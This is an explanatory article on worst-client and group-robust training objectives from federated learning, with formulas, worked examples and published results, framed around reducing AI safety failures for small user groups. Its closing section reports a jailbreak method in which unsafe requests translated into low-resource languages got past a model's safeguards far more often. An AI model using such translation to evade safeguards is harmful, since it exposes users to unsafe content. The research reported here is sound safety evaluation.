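# Worst-client objectives from federated learning as a way to reduce safety failures in small user groups

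## Why average training can leave small user groups exposed

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions that hold them, such as phone owners or hospitals, which are called clients. Developers usually train the model to do well on the average training example. A worst-client objective instead trains it to do as well as possible for the client it serves worst. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) proposed such an objective for federated training in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, and other researchers have applied the same idea to centralised training and to language models. In AI safety, it might help reduce failures that fall mainly on small groups of users, such as dangerous advice to someone in a crisis.

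### What an average hides

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. A language model that has to predict the next word, for instance, incurs a high loss when it gave a low probability to the word that actually followed. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, step by step so as to lower the loss. In average training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation, the quantity to lower is the mean loss over all training examples. If the examples come from several groups, that mean is

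$$L(\theta)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,L_k(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L_k$ for the mean loss of group $k$, $n_k$ for its number of examples and $n$ for the total. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has a weight of 0.01.

Suppose that 99% of a chatbot's users encounter harm in 1% of their conversations, and the other 1% encounter it in 30%. If everyone uses the chatbot equally often, the average rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%. The developer then changes the model, and the rates become 0.7% and 40%, which lowers the average to 1.09%. Per million conversations, the number of harmful ones falls from 12,900 to 10,930, but the number in the small group rises from 3,000 to 4,000. A developer who looks only at the average will release the change. Because the large group has 99 times as many users, its 0.3-point improvement outweighs any increase of less than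 29.7 points in the small group's rate, so the average would still have fallen if that rate had risen to 59%.

OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so even 1% of them is over ten million people. Some groups at serious risk are much smaller than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that only 0.01% of all messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so averaging over messages would give these emergencies about a seventh of the weight that averaging over users would.

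OpenAI addressed both problems directly. It defined the unwanted responses with clinicians, trained the model further, and estimated that the rate of responses below its standard fell by 65% in each area. Such work can help a small group without a new training objective, but only after someone has thought to look for that group.

The chatbot's harm rates are invented, but experiments on accuracy show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. With average training, it classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those in the worst-served of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, less than 1%.

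*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for a small group. The disparity can grow because people whom a system serves badly tend to leave, the developer retrains on data from those who stayed, and the next model serves the shrunken group even worse. In the paper's simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. Chance fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer examples, average training then favoured the other, and after 500 rounds almost no examples from the smaller group remained. The simulated users left in proportion to the error rate, but real users may be more patient or have nowhere else to go, so the simulation is a poor guide to how fast a real group would shrink.

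### Federated learning and clients that differ

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as typed messages and photographs, which are private and often bulky. In each round of training, a central server sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and returns the updated parameters. The server then averages these, weighting each client by its share of the examples, and starts the next round from that average. The raw data never leave the client, though the returned parameters can still reveal something about them. This procedure is called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Because it weights clients by their share of the data, it is average training done without collecting the data in one place.

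Data are independent and identically distributed (iid) when each example is drawn separately from the same source. Data on phones are non-iid because one person's messages do not represent everybody's. Heavy users also store more examples than light users. Which phones join a training round can also depend on who owns them, because phones take part while they charge. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English will probably plug in their phones at different times.

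Such differences slow training down. In *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that FedAvg still converges for a mathematically convenient class of losses if the step size shrinks over time. With a constant step size, the result stays some distance from the optimum. That optimum minimizes the average loss, and Mohri and colleagues questioned whether this is the right goal. They imagine a developer whose data comes mostly from expensive phones, where 70% of owners are software engineers or other technical users. Most people own cheaper phones, and only 5% of those owners are technical users. FedAvg could converge perfectly on this data and still produce a model suited to owners of expensive phones rather than to most people.

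Developers can use the same procedure to adapt a language model to data that several organisations will not share. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* with three clients, one with stereotyped answers and two with clean ones. They then tested whether the shared model preferred stereotyped sentences, on a scale where 0 is neutral. LLaMA 3, an open model from Meta, scored 21.06 after FedAvg, higher than when all three clients had clean data (18.24) or all three had biased data (20.29). The test measured preferences between sentences, not harm to users, but the results are relevant to any scheme that changes client weights. A client's loss may be high because the model works poorly for its users or because its data are bad, and giving bad data more weight would spread the damage to everyone.

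### The worst-client objective in one line

With $L_k(\theta)$ now standing for the mean loss of client $k$, the worst-client objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_k\;L_k(\theta)$$

In words: choose the parameters for which the largest client loss is as small as possible. The size of the client has dropped out of the formula. In the chatbot example, with harm rates in place of losses and groups in place of clients, the worst value goes from 30% to 40%, so the change counts as a deterioration. (Mohri and colleagues use a more general form, the agnostic loss, which takes the maximum over a permitted set of mixtures of clients.)

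Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, applies the same formula to centralised training, where all the data sit in one place and $k$ runs over groups of examples. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to neural networks. A group may correspond to a single client, such as one hospital and its patients, or it may span many clients, such as the millions of phones owned by a chatbot's Hindi-speaking users.

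Adopting this formula means taking a moral position. The changed chatbot produced 1,970 fewer harmful conversations per million, so someone who cares only about the total would keep it. Hashimoto and colleagues defend the priority of the worst-off with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off group fares. Taken literally, that ranking can also be unattractive. It would place a model that harmed both groups in 29% of conversations above the original chatbot, whose highest group rate was 30%, even though the model's average rate would be more than twenty times as high. The maximum also doesn't distinguish that model from one that harms the small group in 29% of conversations and the large group in 1%.

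### Where averages enter the training of language models

Developers train a language model in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) teaches the model to continue text, and another 100 billion tokens of selected material strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can often check. The order varies between developers. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before training on preference pairs, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

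Preference tuning has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt $x$, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model $r$, a network that gives each answer a score. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$. The developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can put

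$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

in the place of $r(x,y)$ and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability before tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. DPO is easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights.

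The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ in the loss denotes an average over all comparisons, regardless of who made them. A developer could replace this average with a maximum over groups in the fine-tuning loss, the reward model, the DPO loss or the reinforcement learning. The choice matters because a small group can lose out even when the reward model judges its preferences accurately, if the language model is then trained to maximise the average reward over all users' prompts.

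Small groups also supply few preference comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the conversational version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples but only 260,000 preference pairs. A group with a proportional 1% share would supply 2,600 pairs, and a group of 0.07% about 180. Even these numbers may be too high, since a GPT model judged some of the pairs and no group of users is guaranteed a share. Companies with private data have a similar gap between judges and users. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages crowd workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, and these workers may not resemble the models' users.

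### Three separate questions

Mohri and colleagues proved that their algorithm for minimising the largest group loss converges when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them. A low training loss may also fail to help the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network may fit nearly every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost nothing for the worst-group objective to improve. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO with ordinary settings reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as average training.

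Whether a lower worst-group loss means less harm depends on what the loss measures. The DPO loss falls when the model ranks answers as the annotators did, so if the annotators for some group preferred flattering answers to safe ones, a lower loss for that group would mean more harm. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* lists reward over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps rising while its answers get worse, among the documented failures of RLHF. A developer also has to track both harmful compliance, when a model gives unsafe content or advice, and over-refusal, when it declines a harmless request, because a model that refused everything would show no harmful compliance in any group. Most published experiments with worst-group objectives measure neither failure. They report accuracy, success at predicting text or agreement with opinion surveys, and a gain on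 any of these does not show whether harm fell.

An overall safety rate can hide failures in a small user group. Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and reports an overall rate of harmless responses, which was 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds). If all 112 combinations of language and area counted equally, a fall from 95% to 50% in one of them would lower the overall rate by only 0.4 points. Separate figures for each language would show whether a model did worse in one of them, but not whether it did worse with people in a manic episode, who may speak any of the seven.

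Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label, although the model does not receive these labels when it is used. Hashimoto and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the developer knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. The developer therefore cannot compute the largest group loss, and the training method can use only the losses of individual examples.

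## The worst-client objective: definition, algorithm and guarantee

When a developer knows which client each example came from, they can define training for the worst-served client as a precise mathematical problem. Mohri and colleagues start from the mismatch between the phones that supply the data and the people who later use the model. A developer who cannot predict the mix of users can train the model for the least favourable mix.

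### The agnostic loss

Let $L_k(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on new data from client $k$, and let there be $K$ clients. Mixture weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ are non-negative numbers that sum to one and state how much each client counts. The agnostic loss is the highest expected loss over a permitted set $\Lambda$ of such weights:

$$L_\Lambda(\theta)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

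If $\Lambda$ contains every possible choice of weights (the full simplex), the agnostic loss equals the largest client loss, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term and equals it when that term has all the weight. For two clients with losses of 0.2 and 0.8, equal weights give 0.5, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.74, and weights of 0 and 1 give 0.8. With this $\Lambda$, minimising the agnostic loss is therefore the worst-client objective.

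A smaller $\Lambda$ gives a milder objective. If no client may have a weight above 0.6, the agnostic loss in the same example is 0.56. If $\Lambda$ contains only the clients' shares of the data, there is nothing to maximise over and the method reduces to average training. The developer's choice of $\Lambda$ thus reflects how far they think the mix of users might drift from the mix in the data.

The definition covers only mixtures of clients that took part in training. For users whose data match no such mixture, Mohri and colleagues' guarantee has an extra term that grows with the distance from their data to the nearest permitted mixture. Reweighting cannot protect a group that is missing from the data.

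### A worked case with two clients

Mohri and colleagues proved that average training can miss the lowest possible agnostic loss by a fixed amount, however much data the developer collects. Their proof uses two clients who always submit the same input, to which the right answer is either 0 or 1. For client 1 the answer is always 1. For client 2 it is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. A model is then a single number $u$, the probability that it gives to the answer 1. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for such predictions, the two clients' losses are

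$$L_1=-\ln u,\qquad L_2=-\tfrac12\ln u-\tfrac12\ln(1-u)$$

If both clients supply equally many examples, three quarters of all answers are 1, and minimizing the average loss gives $u=0.75$. Client 1's loss is then 0.288 and client 2's is 0.837. The worst-client objective gives $u=0.5$, where both losses are 0.693. Client 2's loss falls by 0.144, client 1's rises by 0.405, and the mean loss rises from 0.562 to 0.693.

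No model can bring client 2's loss below 0.693, because its answers are coin tosses. The worst-client solution is the model that client 2 would have trained alone, and client 1 gets the same model even though a perfect one exists for it. The example is extreme because it was designed to prove a theorem, but real clients also differ in how predictable their data are. The maximum loss does not distinguish a client neglected in training from one whose data no model could predict well.

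### Training as a game between parameters and weights

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of an average from a few sampled examples. This does not work directly for the agnostic loss, which is a maximum. Mohri and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a learner chooses parameters to lower the weighted loss and an adversary chooses weights to raise it. Their algorithm, Stochastic-AFL (for agnostic federated learning), starts from initial parameters and weights and repeats four steps.

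1. Sample examples and estimate two gradients. In the gradient for the parameters, each client's contribution counts in proportion to its current weight. The gradient for the weights is simply the list of client losses, because adding a little to $\lambda_k$ adds $L_k$ times that amount to the total.
2. Move the parameters a small step downhill. If they leave their permitted range, return them to the nearest point inside it.
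3. Move the weights a small step uphill, so that the clients with the highest losses gain the most.
4. Project the weights back onto $\Lambda$, which means replacing them with the nearest permitted weights.

The final model is the average of the parameters from all the rounds.

In the two-client case, suppose that the weights are equal, $u$ is 0.75 and the step size for the weights is 0.1. The uphill step adds 0.029 to client 1's weight and 0.084 to client 2's, raising them to 0.529 and 0.584. These sum to more than one, so the projection subtracts 0.056 from each, leaving 0.473 and 0.527. As client 2's weight grows, the learner's best reply moves from 0.75 towards 0.5. At the equilibrium, client 2 has all the weight. The last line of the algorithm averages the two players' positions because they can circle an equilibrium without settling on it, while their average approaches it.

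After $T$ steps, the expected gap between the agnostic loss of the averaged model and the lowest achievable one is at most

$$\frac{3R_\theta\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+G_\theta^2}+3R_\lambda\sqrt{\sigma_\lambda^2+G_\lambda^2}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where the $R$ terms measure the size of the permitted ranges, the $G$ terms bound the gradients and the $\sigma$ terms bound the noise in estimating them. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, which excludes neural networks.

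The noise term also depends on the number of clients. The least demanding way to estimate the gradient for the weights is to pick one client at random, multiply its loss by $K$ and use zero for every other client. The variance of this estimate can be as high as $K^2M^2$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, so the bound may require a hundred times as many steps for ten times as many clients. Sampling an example from every client reduces the variance by a factor of $K$, but each step then has to reach every client, which is feasible with a dozen hospitals but not with millions of phones.

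### What the guarantee costs a small client

A model that does well on every client's training data may still do badly on new data from the same clients. Mohri and colleagues bound the difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every model in the chosen family and every permitted mixture:

$$L_\lambda(\theta)\;\le\;\hat L_\lambda(\theta)+2\,\mathfrak{R}(\lambda)+M\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{s(\lambda)}{2n}\,\log\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}}$$

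On the left is the expected loss on new data from the mixture, and $\hat L_\lambda$ is the loss on the training data with the same weights. The term $\mathfrak{R}$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family of models can fit pure noise. $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is a finite list of mixtures that comes within $\epsilon$ of every permitted one, and $n$ is the total number of examples. The remaining quantity, $s$, is the skewness:

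$$s(\lambda)=1+\sum_k\frac{(\lambda_k-n_k/n)^2}{n_k/n}=n\sum_k\frac{\lambda_k^2}{n_k}$$

The skewness measures how far the weights depart from the clients' shares of the data. When the weights equal these shares, the skewness is 1 and the formula reduces to a standard result for average training.

Take one client with 9,900 examples and another with 100. If all the weight goes to the small client, the skewness is $10{,}000\times 1/100=100$, and $s/2n$ is 1/200. A training set of 100 examples in all would give the same value. The large client's examples may still help the model find patterns that both clients share, but they do nothing to shrink this term. The ratio $n/s$ works as an effective number of examples: 10,000 when the weights match the data, 396 when they are equal, and 100 when the small client has everything. Over the full simplex, the skewness is $n$ divided by the size of the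 smallest client. (The paper prints $1/n_k$ at this point, which omits a factor of $n$.)

A typical phone holds a few hundred examples. If the objective treats each phone as a separate client and allows any mixture, the guarantee for a population of millions is hardly better than for a model trained on one phone. Mohri and colleagues suggest keeping the weights near the data shares, either by capping the skewness or by subtracting a penalty proportional to it. In the example above, a cap of 25.25 would keep the small client's weight at or below one half. A developer who has some idea of which mixtures are likely can also add a prior that makes unlikely mixtures count for less.

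They also suggest pooling clients into clusters and protecting the worst cluster. Each cluster should have many examples and fairly uniform data. An algorithm can form the clusters from similarities between the clients' data, or the developer can use known attributes, such as a phone owner's native language or the app in which they type. A hundred phones with 300 examples each make a cluster of 30,000 examples, which is enough for the bound to be useful. But a cluster's average can still hide a badly served minority within it.

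### Three experiments

Mohri and colleagues compared average training with the worst-group objective over the full simplex on three datasets. They measured accuracy on the first two, where higher is better, and perplexity on the third, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 80 means that predictions of the next word are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely words.

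| Dataset and group | Average training | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census: doctorate | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Adult census: no doctorate | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Adult census: overall | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Fashion MNIST: shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Fashion MNIST: pullovers | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| Fashion MNIST: T-shirts | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Fashion MNIST: overall | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Language model: documents | 96.98 | 86.33 |
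| Language model: conversation | 62.50 | 78.48 |
| Language model: overall | 68.18 | 79.98 |

The model, a logistic regression, had to predict from the census records in the Adult dataset whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the training data had a doctorate. A model trained on those 413 alone was 73.6% accurate on people with doctorates, so for this group the worst-group objective closed about half of the accuracy gap between average training and this specialised model. The specialised model was only 53.1% accurate on everyone else, a drawback the worst-group objective avoided.

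Fashion MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes. The groups here were three types of garment that a simple classifier tends to confuse, so the experiment tests the optimisation more than fairness to users. This was the only one of the three experiments where the overall figure improved. Shirt accuracy varied between the 50 runs by 7.8 points with average training and 6.0 with the worst-group objective, so the gain of 3.3 points is less certain than it looks.

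The language-model experiment comes closest to present-day uses. It trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, on about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue and about 50,000 longer ones from the Penn Treebank, a collection of written documents. The convergence proof does not apply to LSTMs, but the method still had the intended effect of lowering perplexity on documents, most of the way towards the 83.97 of a model trained on documents alone. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.12 on documents but rose by 0.23 on dialogue. All of these results concern prediction, and none of them measures harm to a user.

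### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing the gap between groups by making the better-served groups worse off. It happened to some extent in all of these experiments. Out of 10,000 people with the same make-up as the Adult data, about 127 have a doctorate. Compared with the average model, the worst-group model correctly classifies two or three more people with doctorates and about 200 fewer people without them. If every error were a piece of dangerous advice, switching to the worst-group model would cause more than 80 errors for each one it prevented.

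Mohri and colleagues reply that their objective does not make the other groups worse off when those groups' performance does not affect the worst-off group's loss. On this view, the people without doctorates lose accuracy only because one model has to serve both groups and could not otherwise do better for the smaller group.

The worst-client objective uses only the maximum client loss, so it ignores every loss below the largest. In *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) attribute this problem to groups being given zero weight, and they require every group to keep at least a small weight.

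In the two-client case, client 1 had no weight at the equilibrium. Giving each client a minimum weight of 0.1 moves the solution from $u=0.5$ to $u=0.55$, and the losses become 0.598 and 0.698. Client 1's loss falls by 0.095 while client 2's rises by only 0.005, so the last small improvement for the worst client had greatly increased the other client's loss.

### A dial between the average and the worst client

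Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, objected that the worst-client objective is rigid, and that its inventors had tested it on networks of only two or three devices. They borrowed an alternative from wireless engineering, where operators divide bandwidth among users and want to balance total traffic against a decent service for everybody. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, raises each client's loss to a power:

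$$\min_\theta\;\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\frac{L_k(\theta)^{q+1}}{q+1}$$

At each training step, client $k$ then has an influence proportional to $\frac{n_k}{n}L_k^{\,q}$. With $q=0$ this is average training. As $q$ grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and the objective approaches Mohri and colleagues' one. Solving the two-client case for different settings gives these losses:

| Objective | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean |
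|---|---|---|---|
| Average training ($q=0$) | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.397 | 0.756 | 0.577 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 0.526 | 0.710 | 0.618 |
| Worst-client, minimum weight 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.698 | 0.648 |
| Worst-client | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Moving from $q=0$ to $q=1$ gives client 2 more than half of its maximum possible improvement, with about 11% of the corresponding increase in the mean. This strongly supports making $q$ adjustable, at least when the clients are of equal size.

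A moderate $q$ may do little for a very small group, because the formula still weights each client by its share of the data, and these weights only lose their importance when $q$ is large. For example, a client with 1% of the data and three times the loss of every other client has 2.9% of the influence at $q=1$ and 71% at $q=5$. The method also allows a developer to start from equal shares instead of data shares, but the developer would then have to decide what counts as one client.

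Li and colleagues recommend training several models with different values of $q$ and choosing among them. Their algorithm, q-FedAvg, reduces the tuning this requires by using the step size tuned for one value of $q$ to calculate the step sizes for the others. Across their datasets, the variance in accuracy between devices fell by 45% on average, with no loss of average accuracy. But variance can fall because the best-served devices get worse as well as because the worst-served devices improve.

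### Fewer messages between server and clients

Stochastic-AFL updates the client weights at every step, and each update requires clients to send data to the server. Federated Averaging communicates less often because each client takes many training steps before sending its results. This is harder to do with the worst-client objective because the right client weights depend on losses that keep changing during those steps.

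Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*, solved this with a random snapshot. Their algorithm, DRFA, picks clients with probabilities equal to the current client weights, so clients with high losses train more often. Each chosen client takes a fixed number of local steps, then returns its final model and a snapshot from a randomly chosen step. The server averages the final models and the snapshots separately. It then sends the averaged snapshot to a new random set of clients, which report their losses on it, and uses those losses to update the client weights. Multiplied by the number of local steps, the snapshot losses give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the updates that a step-by-step algorithm would have made.

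For convex losses, DRFA's gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{3/8}$, slower than the $1/\sqrt T$ of Stochastic-AFL, but its $T$ steps need only about $T^{3/4}$ rounds of communication. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, Stochastic-AFL needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. DRFA needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$ steps, which take about $(1/\varepsilon^{8/3})^{3/4} = 1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. DRFA is therefore guaranteed to use fewer rounds for the same number of steps, but not to reach the same gap in fewer rounds.

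The experiments were more favourable to DRFA. Deng and colleagues divided Fashion MNIST among ten clients, with one type of garment each, and counted the rounds until the worst client's accuracy reached 50%. DRFA needed fewer rounds than Stochastic-AFL or q-FedAvg, and Federated Averaging had not reached 50% after 300 rounds. DRFA also matched Federated Averaging's average accuracy over the first 100 rounds. The comparison with q-FedAvg is weak because $q$ was 0.2, which gives a client with three times the loss of another only 1.25 times the influence.

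*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to real phones. The paper, which Mohri and Suresh co-wrote, follows their earlier advice to protect groups of pooled data. A group can be a cluster of phones, such as those in one country, or a type of data found on many phones, such as emails. In each round, the server sends the model and a list of group weights to a random set of phones. Each phone measures the model's loss on its data for each group, trains for a while on the weighted data, and returns its parameters, the initial losses and the example counts. The server multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Each round needs only one exchange between the server and the phones, whereas DRFA needs two.

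This design also works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals to the server only sums over many phones. The server can then measure how well the model serves a group without identifying the phones in it. Each phone must still have a record of its group, so the technique does not help with groups that nobody has recorded.

Ro and colleagues tested the algorithm in a live Spanish-language keyboard app, with about 1.5 million phones and 141 million sentences. The three groups were users in Argentina, a set of Latin American countries, and the United States.

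| Users | Perplexity: Federated Averaging | Perplexity: agnostic | Accuracy: Federated Averaging | Accuracy: agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 | 11.9% | 12.3% |
| Latin American countries | 50.5 | 60.6 | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| United States | 44.2 | 52.2 | 10.5% | 9.6% |

The highest perplexity in the table rose from 56.0 to 60.6, so by the worst-group objective's standard the new model is worse than the one it was meant to replace. The paper presents the result as a success because Argentina, which had the highest perplexity under average training, improved. The new model's figures are close to those of a model trained on Argentine phones alone (55.0, 62.2 and 52.8), so the weights may have moved too far towards Argentina and failed to move back. Mohri and colleagues' reply about levelling down does not cover this case, because it concerns the exact solution. An algorithm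 that stops short of that solution can make some groups worse off without lowering the maximum.

The worst-served group is different when measured by accuracy instead of perplexity. Users in the United States already had the lowest accuracy before the new model, which lowered it further.

The method did better on other data. For questions and answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, it lowered the perplexity of answers from 53.1 to 51.9 but raised that of questions from 43.4 to 52.7, so a slight drop in the maximum came with a much larger rise for questions. In a handwriting task with 500 high-school writers and 2,900 census workers, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for the students and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for the census workers, a trade-off many people would accept.

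### Groups spread across many clients

A model can perform equally well on all clients and still fail a group that is present in each of them. Suppose two hospitals both have 90% of their patients from group A and 10% from group B. If patients within a group are alike, both hospitals have the same loss for any model, and shifting weight between them leaves group B's weight at 10%.

Papadaki and colleagues worked out when protecting the worst-off client also protects the worst-off group. The weight each group receives depends on the clients' weights and on the mix of groups within each client. If one hospital has 10% of its patients from group B and another has 40%, no choice of hospital weights can give group B less than 10% or more than 40% of the total weight. If the group weights that would best protect the worst-off group can be reached by weighting clients, the worst-client solution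 also solves the group problem. If they can't, the two objectives can lead to different models. The weights can always be reached if every group has at least one client made up entirely of its members. The weight needed to protect people in a mental-health crisis would probably be out of reach, because they are a small minority in any country or hospital.

Their algorithm, FedMinMax, therefore attaches the weights to groups. The server sends out the model and the group weights, with each weight divided by that group's share of the data. Every client takes one training step on all its examples, weighted by group, and returns the new parameters and its mean loss for each group. The server combines the losses across clients, updates the group weights and averages the parameters. Papadaki and colleagues proved that this produces exactly the same model as training on all the data in one place,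 so any convergence guarantee for the centralised method also applies to FedMinMax. However, the algorithm requires every client to take part in every round, take only one step per round, and have a group label for each example.

In experiments with 40 clients, Stochastic-AFL matched FedMinMax only when each client held data from a single group, as the theory predicts. When the groups were spread across clients, q-FedAvg often performed better on the worst group than Stochastic-AFL, but neither did as well as FedMinMax. The groups were not always demographic. On two of the image datasets they were the types of object to recognise, and on the Adult data they combined gender with income, which the model had to predict.

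The researchers also tried a variant with a separate weight for each group within each client. In a Fashion MNIST test with groups spread evenly over the clients, the worst group's loss was 0.316 with ten clients and 0.346 with forty. Splitting a group into smaller pieces should make its loss harder to estimate, but the results varied by about 0.08 over three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

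### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on federated learning mostly treats the worst-client objective as one end of a range. *FAIRVAR* (2025) places the worst-client method, Stochastic-AFL, at one end of q-FFL and Federated Averaging at the other. It notes that the worst-client method works best with few clients and can leave large differences between them. *FedeRage* (2026) minimises the worst expected loss within a neighbourhood of a chosen data distribution, and the size of the neighbourhood sets the position between average training and the extreme case. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (2025) lists other variants, including FedRobust, which guards against certain systematic distortions of the clients' data, and DR-DSGD, which is for networks without a central server.

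*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the methods directly on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, divided among ten clients with different mixes of labels. The worst-client methods generally gave the worst client higher accuracy than Federated Averaging. DRFA reached a given worst-client accuracy in fewer rounds than Stochastic-AFL. This confirms the earlier experiments and again goes against the theory, because DRFA's guarantee gets worse when clients take several local steps. The study did not include q-FFL or FedMinMax, so it does not show whether a dial or group-level weights would have done better.

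Bai and colleagues also propose AFL-BR, an algorithm for federations with many clients. It raises the weights exponentially with the losses, as agnostic federated averaging does, but resets them all to the same value at regular intervals. The resets let a client whose weight has fallen almost to zero regain weight if its loss later rises. The number of rounds in earlier guarantees grows at least with the square of the number of clients, while the number in the new guarantee grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of clients. Going from 20 to 1,000 clients multiplies the old bound by 2,500 and the new one by about five.

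To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwriting, with each writer as a client. AFL-BR and DRFA needed similar numbers of rounds for 20 and 50 writers, and AFL-BR needed fewer for 100, 500 and 1,000. The objective can therefore work with far more clients than the two or three in the original experiments. But the researchers used only the writers who had supplied the most samples, which left out those with the least data, for whom the skewness term is largest.

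## Choosing the groups and the measure of harm

To use a worst-client objective, a developer has to choose a list of groups and a loss that measures how badly the model serves each one. Choosing them sensibly requires knowing which groups safety failures affect. Researchers have compared failures across languages, users' backgrounds and the communities that harmful text targets.

### Languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. This raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The leading developers have since closed most of this gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) ran a similar test, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali,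 Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in languages with a lot of training data, such as English and Chinese. The MultiJail questions have been public for about three years, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

Smaller open models still show the gap. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduced RefusEU, a dataset in twelve European languages with 1,400 harmful test requests per language. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests in the six high-resource languages and 18.5% in the six low-resource ones. The figures for the larger 70B version were 1.6% and 4.4%. The researchers class both Polish and Latvian as low-resource, but the small model failed on 2.3% of requests in Polish and 34.6% in Latvian. A developer who treated low-resource European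 languages as a single group would underestimate the failure rate in Latvian.

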